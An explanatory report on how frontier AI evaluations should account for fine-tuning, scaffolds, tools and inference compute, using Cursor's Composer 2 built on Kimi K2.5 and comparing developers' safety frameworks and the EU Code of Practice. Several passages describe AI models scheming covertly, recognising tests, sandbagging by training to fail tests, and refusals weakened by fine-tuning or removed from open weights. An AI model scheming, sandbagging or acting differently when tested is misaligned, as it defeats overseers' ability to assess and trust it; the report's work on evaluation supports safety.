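# Evaluating a frontier AI model together with the fine-tuning, tools and compute added to it

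## From a trained model to a system in use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It can write, work through problems and produce computer code in many fields, but people can misuse these abilities, for instance to break into computer networks. The organisation that trains the model (the model developer) therefore usually tests it before release, in a set-up that the developer chooses.

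People rarely use the model in that set-up. Other organisations train it further on their own data, connect it to web browsers and company files, write software that keeps it working through hundreds of steps, or give it more computing time for each task. These are downstream additions, and anyone who makes them to another organisation's model is a downstream developer. Each addition can change what the model can do and which of its protections still work. People therefore disagree about what evaluators should test together and who should be responsible for which part of the finished system.

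### The route of one model

The companies involved have published an unusual amount about how Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from a trained model to a system in use. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, launched Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5.

Such models begin with pre-training on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the developer refines the raw model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, alternating this with tests until the results meet its specification. At this stage the developer can see all the training data, test logs and weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model.

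Then the developer decides how others can access the model. A closed-weight model stays on machines that the developer or a partner runs, and customers send it requests through an interface (an API). Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights after release. Users can also more easily remove the safeguards meant to prevent harmful use (trained refusals, filters and account checks), and they can run the model where no one monitors it. Either way, most people use a system rather than a bare model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing.

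**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. For example, an insurer might upload fifty old letters, each labelled with the department that handled it, and get back a model that sorts new letters the same way. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets the minimum at ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

Cursor trained its base model on a larger scale. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset, mostly code, and then rewarded it for solving programming tasks in simulated sessions of Cursor's product. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that, according to a Cursor vice-president, the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation used for the final model. Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch and confirmed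 the model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Moonshot described an authorised commercial partnership in which Cursor accessed Kimi through a third company's platform, Fireworks AI. Someone who simply downloads the weights has no such contract with the developer.

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps more control. The insurer's training runs on OpenAI's platform, so OpenAI can check the resulting model, and it does so in 13 categories, from harassment to advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. The categories all concern objectionable content or sensitive data, and the checks don't measure whether the training made the model better at, for example, finding flaws in software. By June 2026 OpenAI was winding the platform down and had closed it to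 new users. A cloud host can run similar checks. Microsoft described, in March 2025 documentation for its Azure service, screening customers' training data and then testing the fine-tuned model before anyone could deploy it.

A **scaffold**, which Cursor calls a harness, is the software around a model that prompts it, manages its memory and lets it act in many steps. The simplest scaffold is a loop that sends the model the task, runs the command it returns, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats until the model signals that it has finished. Long tasks also need a way to manage memory. When a task exceeds the amount of text Composer 2 can take in at once, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary.

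**Tool access** lets the model use other software. In one of Cursor's test tasks, a programmer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts, although the second and third succeeded. The cause is a bug in a separate build tool. The model would have to guess at this without access to the logs of the running service, which it needs to compare with the source code.

**Inference compute** is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answers immediately gives "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps first, considers a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before choosing the coffee bean.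 This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute, because developers also train reasoning models to use the extra steps. But customers can often set how much thinking a model does, and Cursor tested several rival models at high, medium and low effort.

The compute provider, the company that rents out the machines a model runs on, may see more of the model's use than the developer does. During Composer 2's training, Fireworks AI ran the model on clusters in the United States and Europe, which received new weights at every training step. For closed-weight models on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that only AWS operates, and the developer has no access to the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

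The terms can change within months, though. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* page described a setting, required for certain models, that let AWS share customers' data with model developers. By November, the page called that setting a legacy one and stated that no such sharing takes place. Instead, for three of Anthropic's models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic can thus require a check on how customers use its models without seeing the prompts and answers.

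The last party is the deployer, the organisation or person that puts the finished system to use. This could be a software firm whose programmers let Composer 2 edit their code. The firm decides which files, logs and accounts the system can access, and an open-weight release gives Moonshot no way to see any of this.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that downstream developers may also know little about how the underlying model was made and may weaken its safeguards without noticing, while the model developer cannot predict every modification. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Some organisations also have more than one role. Microsoft and Google, for example, both build models and sell the platforms on which others use them.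 The law also has its own definitions of who counts as a provider or a modifier.

### What a system can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold

Evaluators can run three kinds of test at any stage of this chain. Capability tests measure what the system can do. Propensity tests measure what it tends to do when nobody has told it to. Safeguard tests examine whether refusals, filters and account checks stop someone who is trying to get harmful help.

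*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between capability and propensity to scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with what the user wants. Capability here means whether a model can carry out a scheme when instructed to, and propensity means whether it schemes without being instructed. A model could be good at deceiving people but rarely do it.

A downstream addition can change any one of these answers and leave the others roughly the same. Cursor's training mainly changed capability. On CursorBench, a set of programming tasks from Cursor's own engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 per cent and Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent. Two leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 58.2 and 63.9 per cent.

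The training also changed the model's habits. At one point the model began to leave long trains of thought in code comments, or to use the command line as its only tool. Cursor watched for such behaviour and occasionally added rewards to correct it. These quirks were harmless, but they were unintended effects of the training, and nobody could have found them by testing Kimi K2.5.

A model's tendencies can also shift without any training. Ruan and colleagues found that adding a long-term goal to the set-up sharply raised the rate of scheming in all five models they tested. They kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often models scheme in everyday use, but they show fairly clearly that the same weights behave differently under a different instruction.

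Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's refusals. A customer who fine-tunes a model to improve it for some ordinary purpose can therefore make it easier to misuse without knowing it.

A single score can mix two of these answers. When Cursor ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks, and Cursor counted each as a failure. The safeguard therefore lowered a score that appears to measure capability. Someone who got round the filters might have access to a slightly more capable model than the score indicates.

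### From a test score to a decision

US aviation regulators state acceptable risk as a probability. A failure that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast this with frontier AI, where developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protections. It is a rough proxy for risk because it often leaves out who might attack and what else could make an attack more or less likely.

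Whether a model's measured ability crosses a threshold depends on the set-up used to measure it. Suppose Moonshot had set its threshold at 50 per cent on CursorBench. Kimi K2.5 would fall well below it and Composer 2 above it, even if Moonshot had made no mistake in its test.

This is why elicitation matters so much. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability through prompts, tools, compute or fine-tuning. Cursor's published scores show how much the result can depend on who does this work. SWE-bench Multilingual, in the second row, consists mostly of isolated bugs to fix.

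| Benchmark (per cent) | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beats its base model, Kimi K2.5, by 8.6 points when Kimi K2.5 runs in Cursor's harness, but by only 0.7 points when the comparison uses the score Moonshot reported. Cursor gave the models a one-line request to solve the problem and no advice on writing tests, which may explain part of the gap between the two Kimi K2.5 scores. But GLM-5, another open-weight model, scored higher on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness (59.6) than its developer reported (56.2). The largest gain in the table is on Cursor's own benchmark, for which there is no outside figure.

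A low score can mean a weak model or weak elicitation, and a high score shows only that the model can do at least this much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Even a good measurement of a model's capability does not show the marginal risk of releasing it, which is the risk added beyond what existing models and other means already make possible. European transport regulation has a comparable principle, under which a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI companies, however, disagree on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' baselines ranged from human performance and earlier states of the world to their own previous models and competitors' models. If every company compares its release with the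 last one, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows unnoticed. The same reasoning can be applied to downstream additions, because anyone who fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 can argue that the original was already available to download and that only the risk added by fine-tuning counts.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for the wrong conclusion people reach when they judge a whole system by a test of one component. They want audit findings to lapse automatically once key assumptions no longer hold, and they say changes to the model or the software around it can invalidate a finding. By that rule, a finding about Kimi K2.5 would not have carried over to Composer 2. Someone would then have to produce a new one, but it is not obvious who, because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, there is no standard way to list what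 a system depends on or to assign responsibility where one organisation's part meets another's.

There are three main views on what evaluators should test. The first is that a standard test of the model itself is enough. The second is that the model developer should test what a capable user could build from the model with good tools, fine-tuning and ample compute. The third is that someone must also assess the finished system, with the additions and safeguards it has in use.

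## The view that a standard test of the model is enough

Evaluators who take this view publish one set-up and run every new model in it. They fix the prompt, tools, scaffold and token budget (the limit on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt). They leave a safety margin rather than trying to guess what customers will add later. They call for stronger protections while a model is still some way below the dangerous level, and they test again as models improve.

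Hardly anyone defends standard testing alone as a complete policy, and the view is easier to find in practice than in writing. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the companies use model evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Critics of this view give the fullest account of the thinking behind it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call it "model-level governance" and write that it rests on the assumption that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computation and data used to train it. The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, want to keep testing models but add other checks.

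### The base model as the limit

The best argument for the standard test is that additions can only bring out abilities the model already has. A scaffold can let a model retry an attack a thousand times, but that may not help if the model can't understand the code it is attacking.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closest to making this case first-hand, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026). In his simplified picture, training a model to predict text creates abilities that nobody designed, and prompting, fine-tuning and training by reward then draw them out.

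OpenAI tracks the first step with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or chunk of text. For N tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)

p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models have now scored below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Pachocki associates this seemingly modest change with the move from fluent conversation to major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

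Some outside evidence supports the idea of a limit. In a 2026 note on ways to score AI agents, METR cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks, and more reliably, rather than by using less computation. METR sees some reason to think that certain scores were almost out of reach for earlier models at any cost. Similarly, Goemans and colleagues say that developers didn't build reasoning models before late 2024 partly because extra inference compute did little for earlier models.

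So the base model probably does more than anything else to determine what a finished system can do. That doesn't make a standard test of the model enough, because an evaluator can know that the model limits the system without knowing how far below that limit the test result fell.

Pachocki writes that GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning, and that this prompted the later work that produced reasoning models. An evaluator who asked GPT-4 only for immediate answers would have missed this ability. Measuring perplexity would not have revealed it either. Pachocki concedes, in a list of limits reproduced in Mint's *Explained* (2026), that written-out reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. He also stresses that it was not clear in advance that these particular abilities would appear at these levels.

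In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI proposes capability thresholds based on perplexity "used alongside other evaluations". It doesn't claim that perplexity alone is sufficient. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one tracking measure among several.

### Comparing models, and the number of possible set-ups

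A second argument for a fixed set-up is that people can't compare models without one. For instance, Moonshot and Cursor reported different scores for the same model, Kimi K2.5. If every developer reports results from its own best set-up, a regulator can't tell whether a higher score comes from a stronger model or a more carefully built scaffold.

METR treats an agent's score as a function of the money, tokens or time spent on a task. Most evaluators already fix one such budget and report every model's score at it. This works well if scores level off early, but if they keep rising, the ranking of the models can depend on the budget. Suppose model A solves 40 per cent of tasks at $1 each and 45 per cent at $100, while model B solves 30 per cent and 60 per cent. A regulator who saw only the $1 results would worry more about A, even though B is much more capable at $100.

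Evaluators sometimes set a low token budget to keep scores down. METR quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which capped one set of tests at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle. Such a cap is sensible for ranking models but poorly suited to finding out how dangerous the best one is. Evaluators could publish one score at a standard budget for comparison and another at a much higher budget for the safety decision.

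The number of possible systems also makes testing difficult. Five scaffolds, four sets of tools, four token budgets and ten fine-tuned versions make 800 combinations, and each test costs money. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the systems around them. A defender of the standard test can reasonably say that any selection from the 800 will be somewhat arbitrary, so evaluators may as well choose one set-up and understand it thoroughly. However, the standard set-up is only one of the 800, so choosing it is somewhat arbitrary too. Testing every combination is impractical, but that doesn't settle whether evaluators should test one or twenty.

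Goemans and colleagues also concede that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully extend what AI can do. They give language-learning apps, legal assistants and customer-service agents as examples, and doubt that asking the companies behind these to follow frontier safety practices would be feasible or useful. Even Composer 2 scored between two existing models from other companies on Cursor's own benchmark.

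This is a good reason to leave the maker of a language app alone. It is a weaker reason to ignore additions, since a few systems go further. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and according to Goemans and colleagues it was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in autumn 2025. An evaluator concerned with severe harm has to consider these rare systems.

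### How a safety margin works

The safety margin has to cover whatever the standard test misses. Evaluators set the warning level at T − g, where T is the capability threshold and g is the largest gain they expect before the next test. A model that scores below the warning level should then stay below the threshold until the next test.

If Moonshot had set a threshold of 50 per cent on CursorBench, as supposed earlier, a margin of 10 points would have put the warning level at 40. Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, so it would have passed, and Cursor's training would then have raised its score to 61.3. Moonshot would have needed a margin of at least 14 points for Kimi K2.5 to trigger the warning. Allowing for the whole gain of 25.3 points would have meant a warning level below 25, which would also flag many models that nobody will ever improve that much. The margin is therefore only as accurate as the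 forecast of g, which a developer has to make without knowing who will work on its model or how hard.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It promised a "safety buffer" for the gap between rounds. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the company intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". The risk management process in the latest version, 3.1 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), has no fixed interval for testing.

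Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models on a regular schedule. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In late October, however, OpenAI was still using the thresholds from the April 2025 version, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes reviews tied to stages of development.

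| Developer | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The first outside release of a new frontier model. After that, a later version of the model, if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case for accepting its risks. |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months. Between reports, the public release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or, within 30 days of the finding, an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. |
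| OpenAI, November 2026 | A model's move from research to internal use, and from internal use to outside customers. |

Apart from Anthropic's regular reports, all of these triggers depend on something the developer does. If a customer writes a scaffold that doubles the performance of an unchanged model, there is no new version to assess and no new stage to enter. Anthropic's regular schedule helps because each Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, including old ones. The policy requires Anthropic to document its evaluations of those models, but this falls short of a commitment to rerun them with the latest tools.

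Google DeepMind deals with the gap mainly by testing more than the bare model. It tries to apply suitable scaffolds and inference compute so that it assesses the systems others are likely to build. It does this because, as it explains in a note on risk assessment, other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into testing them. Google DeepMind also monitors models after release, and it may test more often or move its warning level if progress is too fast for the buffer. It can move the level the other way when a model sets off the warning but the company judges it to be still far from the threshold.

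An outsider can't learn from any of this how large the buffer is. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside review, calls the update an improvement overall but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little external accountability. Anthropic sets no numerical margin in the main sections of its policy. It says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so there is no settled test score from which to subtract a margin.

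A margin also stops being useful once a model has crossed the threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this means that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI thus defines the threshold for a model with tools. Critical is also the higher of the framework's two cybersecurity thresholds, so Astra has no next level to stay below. Safety then depends on whether the safeguards hold, which a capability test can't establish.

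### The number of people who can reach a capability

Goemans and colleagues reply that additions could make a given capability cheaper to reach, and so available to more people, even if the base-model argument is correct and no scaffold or amount of compute ever takes a system beyond what the best model can do.

They cite Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers applied a new way of using inference compute. Anyone can copy such a method once it is published, whereas training a frontier model remains extremely expensive.

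The danger depends partly on how many groups could do harm. To take invented numbers, if one in a thousand groups would want to carry out a certain attack, the expected number of attackers is 0.1 when 100 groups are capable of it and 100 when 100,000 are. A test of the best model gives the same result in both cases.

The price of a given capability can fall quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra less than two months after it had placed Astra at the Critical level. Help Net Security reports that Terra also meets the Critical threshold and that, by OpenAI's account, it matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. The saving came from a new model, which OpenAI tested and released with the protections it had built for Astra. When the saving comes from combining a published scaffold with an open-weight model, there may be no company in a position to test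 the combination or add protections.

Defenders of the standard test can reply, in part, that if small models only catch up with what the best models could do a year earlier, tests of the best models give everyone a year's notice. That notice is valuable, provided somebody uses it to fix vulnerable software or screen orders for dangerous materials.

Developers can also define a threshold partly by who the user is, as Anthropic does. Its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. But whether a science graduate could succeed with a model's help depends on the tools the graduate can find, so the answer can change when someone publishes a better scaffold, even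 if the model stays the same.

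## The view that developers should test what a capable user could build

People who take this view want the developer to find the best scaffolds and tools before users do, add them to the model and test the result. The developer would then base its release decision on the strongest system that a plausible user could make from the model.

After release, a few users will work harder on the model than its developer did. If a test leaves out an addition that costs a few hundred dollars, any serious attacker would use a more capable system than the one tested. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't withdraw it after someone shows what the addition makes possible.

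Evaluators can do this kind of testing without trying all 800 combinations in the earlier example. They are looking for the highest score, so they can drop a weak scaffold early and spend their time on the combinations that look most dangerous.

### From METR's guidelines to Gemini 3 Deep Think

In March 2024 METR published guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities before scoring it. The aim was to measure the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement".

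METR gave three reasons for testing an improved model rather than the model as it is. Someone may fine-tune the model or change it in other ways, for instance after a theft or an open release. Even if the weights stay secure, it is hard to know how much clever prompts and tools could improve the model once many people are trying. And a developer could train a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do when evaluators work to bring the ability out.

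Under the guidelines, evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. They improve this setup on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. Finally, they review the failures and judge how easily someone else could fix each one.

| Kind of failure | Example from METR | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works for nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success |
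| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but accept it as a failure on the test tasks |
| Trade-off: a fix for one task may cause trouble on another | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it like a bug, or work on it in practice and accept what remains |

Cursor did the opposite, counting GPT-5.4's refusals as failures, because it wanted to know how useful the model was to programmers. METR wanted to know what an attacker could get from it. Counting a refusal as a success can overstate a model's ability, since the model might have failed the task even if it had tried. Removing the refusal and rerunning the task gives better evidence.

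At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. METR said that it had not yet done a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses. It also did not specify how much money or skill counts as "plausible".

OpenAI had made a more specific promise about fine-tuning. Under its original framework, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company planned to fine-tune models for dangerous capabilities and then test them with and without safeguards, at least every time effective training compute doubled.

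Steven Adler, who according to Lawfare previously led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies should train special versions to find out how far someone could push a model on one dangerous ability, such as designing a new biological weapon. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that its public reports didn't make clear that it was following through. Adler relied on published reports, so he could have missed private tests. OpenAI has since fine-tuned an open-weight model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst case.

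One reader replied that he had warned in 2022, when his team was helping to start this kind of testing, that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. Another pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the model is released, because people go on to write better scaffolds. Adler broadly agreed, but added that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those.

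The argument turned to inference compute in early 2026, when critics objected that Google had updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning, without publishing safety results at the same time. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the critics were missing the point, because anyone willing to build a scaffold that used even more compute could already go far beyond Deep Think. Most companies had developed their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference compute made much difference.

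Brown proposed asking how well a model would do if someone spent, for example, $1,000 on inference with a very good scaffold. He argued that if developers routinely did this, releasing Deep Think would probably change little, except that casual users could get a good scaffold more easily.

Mowshowitz partly agreed. He argued that if Google's scaffold was no better than what users could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a similar one when it first released the model, and its competitors should do the same. If the scaffold was better, it needed its own tests. He also thought Brown was underrating skill, because much of the work in using $1,000 of compute well is figuring out how, and a company that sells the finished set-up does that part for its users.

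Deep Think then turned out to be a poor example, because the updated version ran on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent on its own, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's score, and Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent. On this benchmark at least, most of the jump came from the new model, and the special mode added only 7.5 points. People outside Google had been arguing about the release without knowing this.

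Scores at several budgets would have helped them separate the two effects. In the abstract of his talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown recommends replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute, and updating safety frameworks to cover "realistic high-compute use". The UK's AI Security Institute also describes capability as a curve.

Google's practice had varied. It published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for an earlier version of Deep Think. When Google launched Gemini 3, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get Deep Think before subscribers did. According to Mowshowitz, Google maintained that its framework didn't strictly require new tests for the 2026 update, but said it had run some and would share them. He reports that Google later found Deep Think no more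 dangerous than Gemini 3.1 Pro once it took the extra cost into account.

### Choosing an actor and a budget

Taking cost into account makes sense for an attacker with $500, who might get more from many cheap queries than from a few expensive ones. A cost-adjusted score is much less reassuring if the attacker is a state agency that can pay for as many expensive queries as it likes. Evaluators therefore have to decide which attackers they are worried about before they can interpret the score.

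METR's guidelines and Brown's question about $1,000 can be combined into a procedure with six steps:

1. Name the actors of concern, as Anthropic does in its weapons thresholds.
2. Give each actor a budget of money, skill and time.
3. List the fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and inference compute that this budget buys. The list depends on how the developer releases the model, since anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model.
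4. Test the most promising combinations. Evaluators should choose the best one on practice tasks and score it on new tasks, so that they don't mistake a lucky fit for real ability.
5. Compare the best result with the capability threshold, leaving a margin for what the tests missed.
6. Record which combinations nobody tried, and why.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50 per cent on a private set of hacking tasks. With invented numbers, the results might be:

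| Who uses the model | Budget | Strongest set-up found | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in its standard test | Not specified | Fixed prompt, basic tools, one attempt | 22% |
| A beginner | $1,000 and two weeks | A free scaffold from the internet, ten attempts | 38% |
| Five skilled criminals | $100,000 and three months | Their own scaffold, fine-tuning on past attacks, fifty attempts | 57% |

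The model is 12 points below the threshold if the threshold concerns beginners, but 7 points above it if the threshold concerns skilled criminals. On the standard test alone, the model would have appeared to be 28 points below it.

In symbols, the evaluators are trying to estimate:

best result for an actor = max score(s), over every set-up s that the actor's budget can buy

Without the budget limit, this formula would instead describe the most the model can do. Evaluators can't settle that by testing, because someone can always try another scaffold, and a failed search doesn't prove that nothing stronger exists. What a particular actor can get from the model in a given time is a narrower question that researchers can test more directly. In a human uplift study, they recruit people with the right background, give them the model, the money and the time, and compare them with a similar group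 who don't have the model.

More often, specialists try to imitate the actor. They may build in a day something a beginner could never build, which makes beginners look more dangerous than they are. The same specialists may be far less capable than a state agency.

A user with a fixed budget can also do more after release, as prices fall and experts publish scaffolds that beginners can copy. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the company's policy, argues that no small team, however skilled, can draw out everything that the whole internet will after deployment, so developers need to account for this when they set thresholds. In practice, evaluators probably need to give the beginner any scaffold that experts are likely to release before the next assessment.

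Developers also have some room to choose a convenient actor. A company that considers only beginners may never have to test fine-tuning, because it can assume that beginners wouldn't know how to do it. It should explain which actors and combinations it left out.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

EU policy now includes much of this approach. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

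Although the chapter applies to models, not finished systems, its principle of contextual risk assessment covers more than the model alone. Developers who sign the Code recognise that they should also consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing resources available at inference time. The stated reason is that these affect what the model does in practice, including how well its safeguards work.

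Appendix 3 requires signatories to evaluate models using elicitation that is at least state of the art, for example by adjusting inference compute, scaffolds and tools, or by fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the scenario involves a gang of skilled programmers, evaluators must get at least as much out of the model as that gang could.

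Evaluators must also test the model in the way people are expected to use it, for instance with equivalent scaffolds or tools. This covers products the developer is planning or considering. It also covers existing uses of similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

If a signatory were about to release a model like Kimi K2.5 and knew that coding companies already ran similar models in software like Cursor's, it would have to test the model with a comparable scaffold. Whether it would also have to repeat training on the scale of Composer 2's is less clear. The appendix lists fine-tuning among the general techniques, but its examples of matching expected use are scaffolding and tool access. An expensive training run by a legitimate customer might therefore fall outside both minimum requirements, unless a misuse actor could afford something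 similar.

The European Commission's Code is more specific about evaluators' working conditions than about the attacker's budget. Evaluators should have enough compute for long and repeated runs, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks. It sets no sum of money or number of tokens for the imagined attacker, and the developer writes the risk scenarios that determine who the attacker is.

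Signatories must set a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation. They must also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains how they elicited the model's abilities and describes the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If further training, new tools or more inference compute materially undermine that case, they must update the report. A material change in how others build the model into their systems can also require an update.

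This goes further than most of the companies' own triggers for a new assessment, because a customer's new scaffold can trigger one even if the developer has changed nothing. But the developer still has to find out about the scaffold. Signatories also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Staff at the AI Office have to judge whether the elicitation was good enough. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that the office seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier. Staffing and capacity matter because the rule requires the "state of the art", and what counts as good elicitation changes as people invent better scaffolds.

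### What developers disclose

Outsiders rely mostly on the model cards and system cards that companies publish with their models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.

| Developer and model | Inference compute | Scaffolds, tools and prompts | Changes to the model itself |
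|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test | Scaffolds and tools in cyber tests, tools and revised prompts in weapons tests | A version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, in weapons tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts in cyber tests, repeated runs in tests of AI self-improvement | Tools in cyber tests, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant" | Custom training "where relevant", including versions without the usual refusals |
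| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests, 50 in tests for deception | Scaffolds in cyber, machine-learning and deception tests, tools in cyber tests | None listed |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, one model each | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

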